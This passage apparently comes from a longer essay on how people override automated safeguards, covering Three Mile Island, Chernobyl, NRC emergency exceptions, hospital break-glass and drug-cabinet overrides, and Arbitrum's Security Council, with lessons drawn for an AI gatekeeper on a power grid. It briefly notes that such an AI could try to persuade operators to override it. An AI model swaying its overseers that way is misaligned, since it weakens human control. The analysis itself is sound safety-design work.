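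The override carries little risk when the pilot is unconscious, because they will not use it. The risk is greater with a disoriented pilot, who may be sure the aircraft is level and cancel the recovery that would save them. The designers accepted this risk partly because the system intervenes so late that an alert pilot will usually have pulled up already.

The system still relies on its position data and its map, so errors in either can trigger it needlessly. When that happens, it normally pulls the aircraft up, whereas the frozen vanes on the Lufthansa flight put an airliner into a descent. A needless climb can be dangerous if another aircraft is overhead, but it usually gives the pilot more height and more time to take back control.

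## Nuclear plants: from blocked safety systems to a written emergency exception

Nuclear reactors have automatic safeguards that shut the reactor down or start emergency cooling, but operators can often stop or disable them. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators turned off emergency cooling that the reactor needed. At Chernobyl in 1986, they had disabled several protections for a test, although those bypasses mattered much less than investigators first thought. Between the two accidents, American regulators wrote a rule on when a plant may depart from its licence in an emergency and who must approve it.

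### Three Mile Island: turning off the right response

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the water supply to the steam generators failed at a reactor on Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The generators could no longer carry away enough heat, so the pressure in the reactor rose. A relief valve opened, and seconds later the reactor shut itself down. The pressure fell, but the valve stuck open and cooling water kept escaping. Two minutes after the first failure, emergency pumps started automatically and forced more water into the reactor. This was the right response, because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown and has to stay under water.

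The operators stopped the pumps because of a misleading gauge reading. They judged how much water the reactor held from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. Normally that level falls when the circuit loses water. But with the valve at the top of the tank open, water rose into the tank while steam filled other parts of the circuit, and the gauge went off the top of its scale. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compiled a preliminary timeline within days in its *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979).

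| Time after the first failure | Event |
|---|---|
| 3–6 seconds | The relief valve opens |
| 12–15 seconds | The pressure is low enough for the valve to close, but it stays open |
| 1 minute | The pressuriser level starts to rise rapidly |
| 2 minutes | The emergency pumps start automatically |
| 4 minutes 30 seconds | Operators stop one emergency pump |
| 6 minutes | Water in the cooling circuit begins to boil |
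| 10 minutes 30 seconds | Operators stop a second emergency pump |
| 11–12 minutes | Operators restart emergency injection |
| 1 hour 15 minutes to 1 hour 40 minutes | Operators switch off the main circulation pumps |
| 1 hour 45 minutes to 2 hours | The core begins to heat up |
| About 2 hours 20 minutes | An operator closes off the leaking valve |

After the restart, the operators ran the emergency pumps intermittently, apparently still relying on the pressuriser level. They switched off the main circulation pumps to protect them from vibration, and steam in the circuit then kept water from circulating on its own. About half the core melted, according to Control Global's *What Caused the Three Mile Island Accident?*, although people nearby received only a small dose of radiation.

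In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and the crew faced almost the same situation that the Three Mile Island crew later did. Mike Derivan, the Davis-Besse shift supervisor at the time, defends the Three Mile Island crew in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, arguing that they followed their training. If so, replacing them with other trained operators would probably not have helped.

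In the storm, the equivalent mistake would be to trust a faulty meter that showed the overheated line was cool, and so stop the backup controller from disconnecting homes. This kind of override interrupts a protective action already under way, so it can do harm even if the AI proposes nothing.

### Three versions of one instruction

The NRC tried three times in three weeks to define when operators could override an automatic safety system. *Bulletin 79-05* (1979), dated four days after the Three Mile Island accident, told plants with similar reactors to make sure that operators did not do so "without sufficient cause". This would probably have changed nothing at Three Mile Island, because the operators there thought they had sufficient cause. In another April instruction, the NRC asked for a "careful review of plant conditions" before any override, but a crew with a misleading gauge could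 also believe it had done that.

On 5 April, the NRC banned such overrides outright and set measurable conditions for ending emergency injection. If low pressure had started the high-pressure pumps, operators had to leave them running until one of these conditions held:

- both low-pressure emergency pumps were each delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute, and the situation had been stable for 20 minutes; or
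- the high-pressure pumps had run for 20 minutes, and the water entering and leaving the reactor was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point at the current pressure.

If operators could not maintain the 50-degree margin after stopping the pumps, they had to restart them.

At Three Mile Island, the operators stopped the first pump after two and a half minutes and the second after eight and a half. By then the water was already boiling, so the margin was zero. A crew following the second condition would have left both pumps on, whatever the pressuriser gauge showed. The margin is a better guide than the pressuriser level because it measures how close the water is to boiling, which is the danger. The level was only an indirect sign of how much water was left.

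The outright ban lasted 16 days. The NRC's *Bulletin 79-05B* (1979), dated 21 April, added an exception for cases in which leaving a safety system on would make the plant unsafe. Its example was emergency injection that threatened the reactor vessel, the steel container around the core. Cold water under high pressure can crack hot steel, so too much emergency cooling can cause a different accident from the one that led to the ban. The regulators kept the 50-degree minimum but told plants to limit cooling beyond that, and the pumps' running time, to what the vessel could withstand.

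### What the Chernobyl operators had disabled

On 26 April 1986, reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test. The staff were testing whether a turbine slowing down after losing its steam could still power pumps until diesel generators took over.

That September, an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually called INSAG-1. The group relied mainly on what Soviet experts had told a meeting in Vienna. It blamed the accident above all on a series of "wilful violations" by the operators, but warned that the report was unlikely to be correct in every detail. After two Soviet commissions reexamined the evidence, the group revised its account in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7.

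Several of the protections were automatic *trips*, which shut down a reactor or turbine when a reading crosses a limit. The two reports differ on almost all of them.

| Protection | IAEA, 1986 | IAEA, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Disconnecting it violated a safety principle but played no part in the explosion | The chief engineer could authorise this and did; it did not affect the accident |
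| Trip on low water level in the steam drums | Operators disabled it, a serious violation | A trip at a lower water level stayed active |
| Trip on low steam pressure | Operators disabled it, a serious violation | Operators lowered the limit, as the rules allowed; the trip protected the turbine, not the reactor |
| Trip on loss of both turbines | It "would have saved the reactor" | The rules required operators to disable it at low power; it might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier |

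Even the 1992 volume is not entirely consistent. In the main text, the advisory group wrote that nobody had disabled the water-level trip. But one of the Soviet commissions, whose report is in an annex, counted the operators' failure to switch to the stricter limit as a violation.

The most important correction concerns the turbine trip. A shutdown could destroy this reactor because inserting the control rods could at first raise its power. The upper part of a rod absorbed neutrons, which slowed the chain reaction. Below it hung a length of graphite, which absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does. When operators raised the rod fully, 1.25 metres of water remained under the graphite at the bottom of the core. When the rod came down again, the graphite pushed this water out, and the power at the bottom of the core rose before the absorbing part arrived. Complete insertion took 18 seconds.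 At low power the reactor also had a dangerous feedback, in which more steam raised the power, which made more steam.

By the time of the test, the operators had raised almost all the rods. At 01:23:40, one of them pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons the Soviet commission could not establish. The commission concluded that pressing the button started the accident, and cited calculations in which the power increased by a factor of several tens in about five seconds. The advisory group thought that inserting the rods was probably decisive, but that nobody knew for certain what had set off the surge.

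If the commission was right, the turbine trip would have dropped the same control rods into the same core at the start of the test. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, concludes that disabling the trip probably only delayed the accident by 39 seconds.

### What remains of the case against the operators

The advisory group still held the operators partly responsible. The rules required them to shut the reactor down at once if the reserve of inserted control rods fell to the equivalent of 15. Just before the test it was about eight. After the power dropped unexpectedly, they ran the test at 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700 or more, and changed the procedure on the spot without approval. The group called these changes the most reprehensible part of their conduct. It also criticised the plant for treating disabled protections lightly, since the emergency cooling stayed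 disconnected for some eleven hours, much longer than the test needed.

But the plant made the rod limit hard to follow. No automatic protection enforced it. The computer that calculated the reserve was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each result. The operating rules treated the reserve as a way to keep the power evenly spread, so the operators did not know that the emergency shutdown depended on it. Engineers had discovered the graphite effect in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer informed the other plants and promised changes, but made none before the accident.

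Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, thought that even the revised account contained errors. In Nuclear Engineering International, he rejected the assumption that a high flow of coolant had made water boil at the very bottom of the core. An article from IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, still gives the simpler account that most of the emergency shutdown systems were disabled. But the Soviet commission found that the operators had not disabled the reactor's protections against high power and a rapid rise in power.

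The correction changes what a gatekeeper's designers can learn from Chernobyl. If the bypasses had caused the explosion, the remedy would be to make bypassing harder. The Soviet authorities also did this, reporting that disabling the emergency protection now took two keys and that an operating limit prohibited it while the reactor was running. Requiring two keys sets the *quorum*, the number of override holders who must agree, at two. But a second person at Chernobyl would probably also have believed that the shutdown button was safe to press.

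The deeper problem was that the fallback, the emergency shutdown, had stopped working safely. The commission thought that from about 00:30, nearly an hour before the explosion, using it would have damaged the core. A black-box simplex gatekeeper is meant to keep a safe fallback available. It would have refused to let the operators raise so many rods only if its world model had included the graphite effect. Otherwise, it could have certified every step toward the explosion.

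### A licence with an emergency exit

The licence of an American nuclear plant includes *technical specifications*, which set binding limits and state what equipment must work. At a typical plant, operators must shut the reactor down within seven hours if two or more of its emergency water tanks are out of order. Such limits can be wrong for an unforeseen emergency. In July 1982 the NRC's commissioners voted 5–0 to publish a draft exception, as Chilk recorded in *Staff Requirements* (1982). The final rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x) in the Code of Federal Regulations, followed in April 1983.

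In an emergency, a plant may take reasonable action that departs from its licence if two conditions hold, which the NRC explains in a 2013 guide. First, the action must be needed immediately to protect public health and safety, including that of the plant's staff. Second, there must be no immediately apparent action within the technical specifications that would give adequate or equivalent protection. The plant doesn't have to prove that no such action exists, which would be impossible in a few minutes.

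Under a similar rule, the engineer in the storm would easily meet the first condition, because the third line is about to fail. The second condition is harder to meet, because disconnecting 40,000 homes is within the specification and protects the line and the rest of the region. Whether that protection is "adequate" depends on how dangerous the cold is. If residents would just be uncomfortable for two hours, the engineer would have to accept the refusal, even if splitting the substation was safe. If people on ventilators would lose power, the exception might apply. The rule would therefore leave many false blocks in place and allow overrides only when the fallback endangers people.

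Paragraph (y) requires approval before the departure. At an operating reactor, this must come from at least a *licensed senior operator*, who has passed NRC examinations and may direct the people at the controls. The NRC's draft notice *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) explains that the decision passes to more senior managers if they are available. Those managers need neither an operator's licence nor the senior operator's agreement.

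An industry template had required both the emergency director and a senior operator to agree, and the NRC let plants keep that arrangement. Requiring both combines authority with technical knowledge, but it takes longer and lets either person block the action. The NRC's reading follows the chain of command, which makes responsibility clear. But unless a plant requires both to agree, a manager who does not know the controls could order a departure that the senior operator thinks is dangerous.

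The plant does not need the NRC's permission, but it has to report what it did. Section 50.72 requires a call to the NRC within one hour, and Section 50.73 requires a written report within 60 days. The deadline for the written report was 30 days in an earlier version of the guide, the NRC's *NUREG-1022, Rev. 1*. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) extended it, matching deadlines to how soon the regulators needed the information. The call lets them follow an emergency that may still be going on, while the written report can wait until the plant has investigated.

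The one-hour deadline has a precedent in the third bulletin after Three Mile Island, in which the NRC told plants to call within an hour of losing control of the reactor's condition and then keep the line open. At Three Mile Island, a call after one hour would have left roughly 45 minutes before the core began to heat up. Someone outside the control room who wasn't committed to the crew's explanation might have asked about the relief valve. But before calling, the crew would have had to recognise that something was wrong besides the problem they were already treating.

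Prior approval has the same weakness. A senior operator who looked at the same pressuriser gauge would probably have agreed to stop the pumps. The approval rule protects mainly against one person acting rashly or without authority.

The reporting rules would also let a regulator count how often plants use the exception, which is the obvious way to tell whether it has become too easy to use. The 2013 guide does not give a total. It illustrates other reporting duties with real events, including a hurricane in Florida and a forest fire, but gives no example of a departure under 50.54(x). A regulator of AI gatekeepers could improve on this by publishing a yearly count with a short account of each case, so that specification writers could see which limits people repeatedly override.

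The exception lets plant staff decide when an emergency justifies using it. Federal regulations for newer reactor types (eCFR) also allow departures in a national security emergency, but the government decides whether that emergency exists.

### Listing overrides in advance

The general exception covers emergencies that nobody foresaw. When engineers can foresee that a safeguard will do the wrong thing, they can write the override into the emergency procedures, along with the symptoms that justify using it.

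In boiling-water reactors in the United States, an automatic system releases the reactor's pressure if the water level falls too low, so that low-pressure pumps can flood the core. This normally saves the fuel, but if the control rods have failed to stop the chain reaction, a flood of cold water can make the power rise sharply. Under the emergency procedures, operators therefore block the automatic pressure release when the rods have failed. They can see from their instruments that the reactor is still producing power, and they do not need to know why the rods failed.

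The NRC's conditions for stopping emergency injection work similarly, and they also specify when it must resume. Loss of the 50-degree margin is reason enough to restart the pumps, so an operator who stopped them too early doesn't have to admit a mistake or reconsider the diagnosis first.

Such a list lets engineers do the difficult reasoning in advance, when they can run calculations and challenge each other. Reviewers can later compare the recorded temperatures with the written condition, instead of asking whether the operator's judgment was reasonable. An AI would also have less to gain from persuading the operator, because a convincing argument does not change the readings on independent instruments.

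Chernobyl is a warning about relying on a list of permitted overrides. The plant's written procedures specified when operators could or had to disable particular protections, and the operators followed them for the turbine trip. The procedures also left operators to switch between the two water-level limits by hand. The designers had rejected automatic switching because the water level fell to the stricter limit whenever certain other emergency protections acted, so automatic switching would then have shut the reactor down completely. The Soviet commission saw this as part of a pattern in which designers put keeping the reactor running ahead of safety and trusted operators to compensate.

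The safety of a listed override therefore depends on the quality of the analysis behind it. The NRC based its 50-degree margin on boiling, a physical danger that operators could measure. The advisory group found that Chernobyl's operating procedures lacked a satisfactory basis in safety analysis, and nobody had studied how safe the reactor was at low power. An operator who follows a bad list may also be more confident than one who has to improvise.

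Even a good list can fail if the readings it relies on are false. With faulty temperature sensors, the 50-degree rule could lead operators to stop the pumps too soon. A list also cannot cover an emergency that its writers did not imagine, as the NRC's outright ban showed within 16 days. Adding an entry for every conceivable case would not solve this, because operators under pressure could more easily confuse the entries.

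A power company could combine the two American approaches. The engineer on duty could use listed overrides alone, for example by releasing the substation split when a repair crew confirms that ice has damaged a meter.

Such an entry might require that the proof search has timed out without finding a counterexample, and that the crew has confirmed by telephone the state of every line involved. Any release not on the list would need a senior engineer's approval and a call to the regulator within the hour. If the same unlisted release kept occurring, the company would know which entry to add or which part of the specification to correct.

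## Hospitals: when emergency access becomes routine

The nuclear exception works only if emergencies are rare enough for someone to examine each one. Hospital staff override safeguards to open patients' files, take drugs from locked cabinets and dismiss prescription warnings. They may override a safeguard thousands of times a month, too often for anyone to examine every case.

### Breaking the glass

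A hospital's record system normally lets staff open only the files of patients they are treating. If an unconscious man arrives in the emergency department, the doctor on duty may not be registered as treating him, so the system will refuse to open his file, which might mention a dangerous allergy. The doctor can then use break-glass access to override the refusal. *Federated Privileged Identity Management for Break-the-Glass* (Preuveneers and Joosen, 2014) shows a typical screen, with the warning "You are about to override patient security!" The doctor enters a user name, a password and a reason, and the file opens at once. The access is temporary, and the log shows who used it.

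Most safety-critical systems deny uncertain requests, but hospital record systems grant them, as Hystad (2014) notes in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records. Lillian Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that they do so because medical care is too unpredictable for strict rules and because doctors in a crisis need information more than patients need privacy. The balance is different for a power grid, where wrongly allowing an action could black out a region.

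Under the American privacy law HIPAA, eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* requires hospitals to have an emergency access procedure. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) describes this as a procedure for obtaining "necessary" health information during an emergency, so a hospital can choose break-glass access or another method. Hospitals also need audit controls, which D3Rx's *HIPAA Technical Safeguards (45 CFR 164.312)* summarises as ways to record and examine activity. Section 164.312 doesn't set how many entries someone must examine or by when. The government proposed extensive changes to these security rules in January 2025, but McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that a final decision is at least months away.

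Norway's code of conduct is stricter about review. According to Ehelse's *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, staff must justify each emergency access in writing, and the organisation must follow up every one as a departure from normal procedure.

### Half the patients in the log

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system, including the reasons staff gave for overriding refusals. It found that staff did this too often, and in too many parts of the hospital, for it to count as an exception. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, reports that staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves, apparently referring to the same research.

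Hystad's thesis gives monthly figures from Røstad's work at eight hospitals in central Norway. When the system refused access, staff could use an ordinary exception for legitimate work that the access rules did not cover, or emergency access for genuine emergencies. In one month, they used the ordinary exception 54,096 times and emergency access 67 times. The thesis gives these as 17 percent and 0.07 percent of all record look-ups, but the first percentage implies about 318,000 look-ups and the second only about 96,000. At least one percentage must be wrong or have a different base, so the counts are safer to rely on.

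Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes per entry to read the reason, find out why the patient was in hospital and decide whether the employee needed the file. Reviewing the 67 emergency entries would take less than six hours, while the 54,096 ordinary ones would take about 4,500 hours, a month's work for 30 full-time reviewers. The hospitals could instead check one in every hundred ordinary entries, which would take about 45 hours, but an employee who looked up a neighbour once would then have a 99 percent chance of escaping notice.

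Røstad and Edsberg found that many of the stated reasons were uninformative or came from a ready-made menu, and they judged it infeasible to audit the log for misuse. A project cited by Hystad found that at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, a third of the heaviest users of the ordinary exception did not consciously choose a reason from the menu. A mandatory reason field can therefore fill a log with text that is almost useless to a reviewer.

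The informative reasons were also useful because they described work that the access rules should have allowed. Røstad and Edsberg suggested using such logs to find ways to reduce the need for exceptions. If the rules had covered this ordinary work, the hospitals could have concentrated on a set of entries closer to the 67 emergency ones.

Even an unread log has some deterrent effect, since employees know that the hospital can trace what they open. But it can also deter them from reading information they need. In one Norwegian survey of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers, also cited by Hystad, 17.6 percent admitted having read a patient's file at least once without a professional reason. In the same survey, 5.1 percent had at least once avoided reading something they should have read, because the system would record it. In a later survey of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital,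 14.7 percent agreed at least slightly that logging had stopped them from reading information they needed. An engineer who expects a hostile review might likewise leave homes without power rather than release a safe action.

### Software that reads the log

The log at the University of Michigan Health System grew by more than 4 million entries in a single week, too many for any team of people to read. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) presents software that looks for an innocent explanation of each entry. If Dr. Dave has opened Alice's file, the program searches the hospital's database for a link between them, such as an appointment Alice had with Dave or with someone in his department.

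The program explained over 94 percent of accesses. At 4 million entries a week, that could still leave almost 240,000 unexplained, most of them probably harmless. An explained access can also be improper. For example, one of the paper's sample explanations is that the same doctor had opened the file before, which would also apply to a snooper's second access.

Hystad describes a pilot project in Oslo that searched for suspicious patterns instead. Software scored about 7.3 million look-ups, gave 150 of them especially high scores, and left managers with 29 to follow up. That is a manageable number, but we can't tell from it how many improper look-ups had lower scores.

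*Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange* (Hoang, 2026) used a simulated log, so missed cases could be counted. Hoang made 99 of the log's 500 sessions suspicious, for instance by having someone from another institution open a file at night. Simple written rules caught all 99, and about 85 percent of their alarms were correct. A machine-learning method raised fewer alarms but missed some of the suspicious sessions.

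A much larger share of the rules' alarms would be false in a real hospital, where improper access is rarer. The rules wrongly flagged about 17 of the 401 normal sessions, or roughly 4 percent. Staff at Rikshospitalet made over a million look-ups in October 2010. If one in a thousand had been improper, rules with the same error rates would have caught all 1,000 but also flagged about 40,000 innocent look-ups, so only about one alarm in forty would have been correct.

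Reviewers of an AI gatekeeper would have an advantage over hospital auditors, because the search for a proof can continue after the emergency. If a computer finds a certificate for the substation split the next day, the gatekeeper blocked a safe action, at least within the world model. If it finds a counterexample, an engineer should review that override before the others. The result would not show whether the person had a good reason to override at the time, but it would be a more informative way to sort the log than the reason they selected from a menu.

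### The wrong drug at Vanderbilt

Hospitals also keep drugs in computer-controlled cabinets. Normally the cabinet offers a nurse only what a doctor has ordered for the patient and a pharmacist has checked. An override lets the nurse take a drug before the pharmacist's check, because a patient who has stopped breathing can't wait.

On 26 December 2017, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville used an override to get a sedative and withdrew a paralysing drug by mistake. Federal inspectors later reconstructed the events in the *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans.

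The patient, a 75-year-old woman, was recovering from bleeding in the brain. She was anxious about being enclosed in a scanner, so a doctor ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam. The order reached the cabinet's system at 2:47 p.m., and a pharmacist approved it two minutes later. The nurse, who was helping on the ward and training a new colleague, looked for Versed on the patient's list but did not find it. She switched to the override and typed "VE".

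By default, the cabinet searched for generic names, so the results included vecuronium but not Versed. Vecuronium paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing, while the patient remains conscious. The nurse chose the first drug on the list and took it out at 2:59 p.m.

The nurse had gone past several warnings, including a message that the drug was not on the patient's list, a red box with a notice that overrides were for urgent orders, and a vial cap labeled "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". The need for mixing was another clue, because vecuronium is a powder that has to be mixed with liquid, whereas Versed needs no mixing. She read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial but did not check the name again.

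She injected the drug in the radiology department and then left. The department did not yet have the bar-code scanners that other departments used to check medicines. Radiology staff could see the patient on a camera, but the picture was too poor to show whether she was breathing. A porter found the patient unresponsive, and staff called the emergency team at 3:29 p.m. The team restarted her heart, but her brain had gone without oxygen, and she died early the next morning after doctors withdrew life support.

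The cabinet had been right not to offer vecuronium, because nobody had ordered it. The nurse was trying to get around what looked like a false block on another drug, Versed. The override opened a much longer list, from which she could pick the wrong drug, instead of releasing Versed alone. An override tied to the doctor's order would have released Versed or nothing. Similarly, a power grid engineer should be able to release only the exact command that the gatekeeper refused, without re-entering it on an unguarded console.

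The cabinet also logged the override to the minute. That helped investigators, but the patient needed someone to notice within minutes.

### Who was to blame

The hospital dismissed the nurse in January 2018. It then removed vecuronium from the drugs available by override but kept rocuronium, another paralysing drug, because doctors may need it immediately to put a breathing tube into a patient. When inspectors visited that autumn, a pharmacist typed "RO" and selected rocuronium, and the drawer opened. Managers told the inspectors that the danger of delay outweighed the benefit of further restrictions.

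The inspectors faulted the hospital for not adding safeguards against a similar error and for having no policy for monitoring patients after giving them such drugs. The hospital had not reported the death to the state, although one of its officials told the inspectors that it should have. The county medical examiner had heard only of a possible medication error and declined the case.

CMS threatened to end the hospital's Medicare agreement, effective 9 December 2018, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt's Medicare contract after fatal medication error*. The agency accepted a plan of correction on 29 November, according to Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (2018).

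Prosecutors charged the nurse but not the hospital. In March 2022, a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge later sentenced her to three years' probation.

The case against her is that she skipped checks every nurse learns. A hospital official stressed to the inspectors how many safety points she had gone past. In her defence, the nurse said overrides were part of everyday work at Vanderbilt, which had introduced a new record system the month before the death. A hospital pharmacy official testified that the technical problems with the cabinets had been solved by then. If overrides were as routine as the nurse said, the red box was a weak warning, because she would have seen it on many days when nothing was wrong.

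*Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*, from the American non-profit Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), argues that this type of error could happen anywhere, given common weaknesses in hospitals and especially in their use of drug cabinets. *Avoiding the blame game in preventing medical errors*, from ECRI, another patient-safety organisation, objects to the homicide charge because the threat of punishment makes people hide mistakes without preventing them.

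The events at Vanderbilt support ECRI's concern about hiding mistakes. The nurse told the doctors that same afternoon what she had done, and she filed an internal report. The cabinet's log could show that she took vecuronium but not that she had meant to take Versed. If nurses expect prosecution, reviewers may not learn what only the nurse knows. A power company could protect engineers who report an honest mistake while still punishing those who conceal an override or use one for private gain.

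Later safety guidance for American hospitals concentrates on the cabinets. It recommends keeping the list of override drugs short and requiring a doctor's order even for an override. It also recommends making users type at least five letters of a drug's name, so that a search for Versed, entered as "VERSE", could not bring up vecuronium.

### When most warnings are false

Doctors override another safeguard, the warnings in prescribing software, far more often. These appear when a new drug may interact badly with one the patient already takes, or when the patient has a recorded allergy. In most cases the doctor can dismiss the warning and continue. A 2025 review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, reports that doctors in different health systems overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug-interaction warnings, with a median of 87 percent.

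The warnings are often poor, so such figures are not necessarily a sign of recklessness. The same review describes a large hospital where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92 percent of them clinically insignificant, which leaves about four that mattered. The override rate alone can't distinguish a doctor who dismissed only the 44 insignificant alerts from one who dismissed 44 at random. Both would have a rate of 92 percent, but the second would usually miss three or four of the alerts that mattered.

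Some false alerts come from faulty software design. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists one, meant for patients entering hospital, that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Doctors are right to dismiss such an alert, but doing so also gives them practice in dismissing the next one. The January 2026 study *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that overriding can become automatic, so that doctors overlook warnings that could prevent harm.

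Doctors often have sensible reasons for an override. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a 2025 study of blood-pressure alerts for patients with kidney disease, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts. In 650 of these cases, they said they would measure the blood pressure again, review the patient's records or discuss the matter with the patient. But they picked these reasons from a menu, and choosing "will repeat the measurement" doesn't prove that anyone repeated it.

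Better evidence comes from comparing overrides with what the doctor knew. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied warnings for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain common painkillers. Doctors overrode 60 percent of the warnings when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only about 4 percent of the other warnings (37 of 949). They were apparently responding to the patient's history rather than dismissing every warning. Earlier use does not prove that the next dose is safe, so some of these overrides may still have been wrong.

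Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts or make the important ones harder to dismiss. The hospital with 48 alerts per admission withdrew and redesigned its system, which cut the number by 75 percent. An August 2026 study, *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, describes another hospital that divided its prescription alerts into three levels.

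| Level of alert | Number of alerts | Share that stopped the prescription |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The hospital used the mandatory level for fewer than 3 percent of alerts. The study recommends reserving it for drugs that a patient must not have at all.

An AI gatekeeper can't drop its weaker warnings, because it has to block every action that lacks a proof. But it could reserve its strictest release procedure, such as approval by a second engineer, for blocks backed by a counterexample. Engineers would then encounter that procedure less often and have more reason to take it seriously.

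## Arbitrum's Security Council: people who can overrule a proof system

Arbitrum One is a financial network that holds billions of dollars. Its Security Council has twelve elected members, and nine of them must agree before the council can overrule the system that checks the network's accounts, whereas a nurse can usually override a drug cabinet alone. In April 2026, the council used its power to take about $71 million from a thief, and other people soon claimed the money.

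### How a rollup checks its accounts

Arbitrum One is a *rollup*, a blockchain that settles on another blockchain, Ethereum. Both are public ledgers that many computers keep in agreement. Using Ethereum directly is slow and expensive, so a rollup processes transactions elsewhere and periodically reports the results to Ethereum. Users' deposits stay in a *contract*, a program on Ethereum that pays users according to the reports it has accepted. Anyone who got a false report accepted could empty the contract.

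A *proof system* decides which reports the contract accepts. On some rollups, every report needs a mathematical proof that it follows from the transactions under the ledger's rules. Such a rollup closely resembles a verified gatekeeper, with the ledger's rules as the specification. Its task is also easier than a grid gatekeeper's, because the rules determine every balance and physical events such as storms can't make them outdated.

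Arbitrum relies on challenges instead of a proof for every step. Someone posts a report with a deposit, and anyone who thinks the report is false has about a week to challenge it. If someone does, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation, which Ethereum carries out itself. If nobody objects, the report stands without a proof, whereas a gatekeeper by default rejects anything unproven. Arbitrum's approach is safe only if at least one honest person is watching and can afford a challenge.

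Either kind of proof system is a long program that may contain bugs. A bug could let a false report through, or reject honest reports and trap everyone's money. The *Stages update* from L2BEAT, a group that rates rollups, mentions that the proof system on another rollup, OP Mainnet, had bugs in August 2024. Most large rollups therefore have a council that can step in.

### Three stages of council power

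Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, describes three stages in the power of such councils. In Buterin (2025), *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, they are:

- **Stage 0:** a simple majority of the council can overrule the proof system, which is therefore only advisory.
- **Stage 1:** at least 75 percent of the council must agree, for example six of eight members. Enough members to block a decision must come from outside the organisation that runs the rollup.
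- **Stage 2:** the council can act only on a provable bug, such as two proof systems giving different answers, and can only choose between those answers.

Arbitrum One is at stage 1. At stage 2, council members judge whether a result is right only if the system has contradicted itself. Buterin's *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap* explains how to make such contradictions visible by combining a mathematical proof, a challenge procedure and a check by a secure chip. If the proof and the chip both approve a result, it is final immediately. If only one approves it, the result becomes final after seven days, provided the challenge procedure also clearly supports it. The council could replace the chip's program immediately, but would have to wait 30 days to change the proof system or the challenge procedure.

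A power company could copy this by running two proof checkers from different teams. If one accepted a certificate and the other rejected it, at least one would have a bug, and the company could let engineers choose between the two results. But this would not help the engineer in the storm, because when the search times out or the world model is outdated, both checkers are correct to return no valid certificate. A strict stage 2 rule would leave those false blocks in place.

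A high quorum also makes a correct override easier to block. L2BEAT described an attack on OP Mainnet, whose foundation could switch off the open proof system in an emergency and rely on trusted reports. Reversing a false report required ten of the thirteen council members. A corrupt foundation could make the switch, bribe four members to do nothing, post a false report, wait seven days and take all the deposits. With a quorum of thirteen, it would have needed to bribe only one member.

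L2BEAT responded by tightening its definition of stage 1. Apart from bugs, blocking withdrawals indefinitely or forcing through a false one must require compromising at least 75 percent of the council. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* proposed going further with a "walkaway test", under which this must hold even if the council never acts again. One respondent objected that such independence from the council belongs at stage 2. Arbitrum One already meets the proposed standard, since anyone can challenge a report and users can force their transactions onto the ledger.

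The test is useful for AI gatekeepers. If a grid is safe only when an engineer answers the phone, the override has become part of normal operation. L2BEAT gives a similar example from the rollup Starknet, where three of twelve council members can take over if the normal operator fails. Running the necessary computers takes a lot of equipment and coordination, and nobody has specified how a user whose transactions are being ignored would contact the council.

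### When is it safer to have no override?

Buterin compares the stages with a simple model. Each council member has a 10 percent chance of being "broken", independently of the others. A broken member signs what they should refuse and refuses what they should sign. The proof system fails with probability p.

At stage 0, Buterin assumes a council of seven in which four can decide. The rollup fails if at least four members are broken:

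Σ C(7, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9⁷⁻ⁱ, for i from 4 to 7 = 0.2728%

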